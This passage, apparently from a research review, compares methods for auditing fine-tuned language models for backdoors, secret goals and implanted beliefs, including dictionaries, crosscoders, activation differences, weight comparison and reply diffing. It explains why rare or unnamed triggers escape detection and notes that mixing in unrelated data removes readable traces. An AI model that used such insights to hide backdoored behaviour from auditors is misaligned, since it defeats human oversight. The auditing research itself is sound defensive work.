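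where F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are on triggered samples) with recall (the share of triggered samples on which the feature fires). A fifth of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could fire on only a quarter of them. With precision 1 and recall 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, which is the highest possible score. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 at the main layer and the crosscoder 0.01. Kumar notes that a crosscoder with a newer sparsity method might do better.

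The difference dictionary clearly has a feature that responds to the trigger. But Kumar picked it out of as many as 30,720 features by using labels that marked which samples contained the trigger, and an auditor with those labels would not need the dictionary.

The feature might also show only that fine-tuning taught the model to attend to the year. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) guard against this mistake by training a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers, which compares the weights of the two models, often ranked the trigger about as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A high rank therefore meant that the model had learned to read the trigger, whether or not the trigger activated a backdoor. Kumar's experiment has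 no such control.

### Finding a trigger that nobody has named

A dictionary can learn a triggered behaviour if its training text contains the trigger. In the earlier example, a rare concept had to appear on about 1 token in 32,000 to be worth as much as splitting a common feature. If sleeper-agent data makes up 1% of the text, a feature that fires on 1 in 100 of that data's tokens fires on 1 in 10,000 overall, which is well above that threshold. Without that data, an arbitrary password never appears in the text. The auditor can't add the password without knowing it, and an auditor who knows it can type it in and watch what the model does. The auditor would then no longer need the dictionary to detect the backdoor, though it might help explain it.

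This circularity is less of a problem when the trigger is common in ordinary text, as mentions of the year 2024 are on the web. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, and a large chat log would include such prompts. Refitting a dictionary to that model on ordinary chat could plausibly produce a useful feature, although the log's replies would not mention whales.

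A feature that detects the right trigger may still reveal little about what the trigger does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies English-French models in which certain words make the model continue an English prompt in another language. Some features detected these trigger words, but intervening on those features had no useful effect. Other features, at a particular point in the model, controlled the switch in language.

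Developers can sometimes avoid the circularity. If someone has planted a backdoor through the fine-tuning data, that data contains the trigger, and the developer can train a dictionary on all of it without knowing which part matters. The stage-wise method works this way, and the dictionary in the original auditing game had the same advantage. Outside auditors seldom have the data, though, and those who do may find more by searching it directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that their backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, while a realistic one might be a small fraction of a large, legitimate dataset. Reducing the share from 20% to 0.02% would make the corresponding feature 1,000 times rarer. A goal that a model learned by trial and error may not be stated in any training text.

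An auditor without the data could generate varied prompts that mention many dates, names, job titles and system tags, but this covers only the triggers that somebody thinks of. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched single words exhaustively, adding each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measuring how much the start of the reply changed. The trigger ranked near the top in only one of six cases. Trying every pair of the roughly 70,000 distinct tokens would mean testing almost 5 billion combinations.

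Their comparison of weights did better, ranking a trigger word first or second in four of the six cases. It requires the original model's weights but no triggered prompts. An auditor could add the highest-ranked words to the dictionary's training text or try them on the model, which would take less work.

A wider dictionary can cover rarer concepts, as Templeton and colleagues found, but no width is enough if the trigger never appears in the dictionary's training text. Even when the text contains the behaviour, widening the dictionary may help only a little. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from about 18,000 features to 114,000, one or two important features became about six related ones. Kumar's dictionary of 3,840 features did as well at the main layer as the one with 30,720. A larger dictionary also takes more compute to train and gives the auditor more labels to read.

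### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

So far, the argument has assumed that a goal leaves no mark on text unrelated to it. For many test models this is wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of general text through an original model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens they calculated

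δⱼ = average over passages of (altered activation − original activation at token j)

using the middle layer. They did not use a dictionary. To read δⱼ, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and looked at which words the model predicted. They also steered the altered model with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the passages had nothing to do with finance.

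The study tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had been trained to keep a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent without access to the answers tried to describe what each model had learned, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 means roughly that the agent identified the general subject.

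| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Here internal evidence clearly helped an auditor that did not know the answer, whereas the dictionary in AuditBench did not clearly help. The comparison with the original model probably explains part of the difference, and these models may also have been easier to audit.

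Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the altered model's activation along δⱼ with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is of no use there. In the third, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that almost any replacement made its predictions worse.

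Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One unrelated document for every ten about the false fact weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In some models the mixing also weakened the false belief, so the loss of the trace may partly reflect a weaker implant. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may not realistically represent models with naturally acquired behaviours, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implanted behaviour.

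Cywiński and colleagues mixed plenty of unrelated chat into their training data, so their results are less likely to depend on a trace of narrow training. The AuditBench transcript models also learned partly from ordinary conversations, which may be one reason they were harder to audit than the document models. Oak's ever-present hedging feature, however, may well be such a trace.

It also complicates the case for refitting a dictionary. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. A dictionary refitted to the altered model can absorb δ by changing its offsets from b_d to b_d + δ and from b_e to b_e − W_e δ. Every feature then has the same strength as before, the loss is unchanged, and no feature has to represent the trace. In the original dictionary, the shift would make certain features fire too strongly on every input. In practice the trace is clearest near the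 start of a text and varies from token to token, so refitting would hide only part of it. Still, an auditor who refits a dictionary should keep the old one and compare the average activations before and after fine-tuning.

Petrowitsch and colleagues got mixed results when they applied the same method to backdoored models. Some backdoors left almost no readable trace on ordinary text without the trigger.

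### Comparing the models' replies

Auditors who have both versions of a model could also compare the models' replies instead of their activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using both versions' replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The alternative runs the replies through a separate "reader" model with a dictionary and picks the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies.

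The two methods were about equally accurate on new replies. Both revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions. The simple method's description of this behaviour always identified the right model when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new pairs. Only the simple method detected that the altered model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The dictionary method tended to give narrower descriptions. For example, when one version of Gemini used more tables, the dictionary method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

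This experiment used the dictionary only on finished text, so examining the altered model's own activations may still be useful. But a dictionary should do better than this result before anyone credits it with finding a behaviour that is visible in ordinary replies.

Both methods failed on a model that Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned to assume every user is a woman. They detected that its replies were shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but they didn't detect the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that none of the replies stated it. Cywiński and colleagues had usually recovered the assumption from the model's activations, but their auditor knew what kind of secret to look for.
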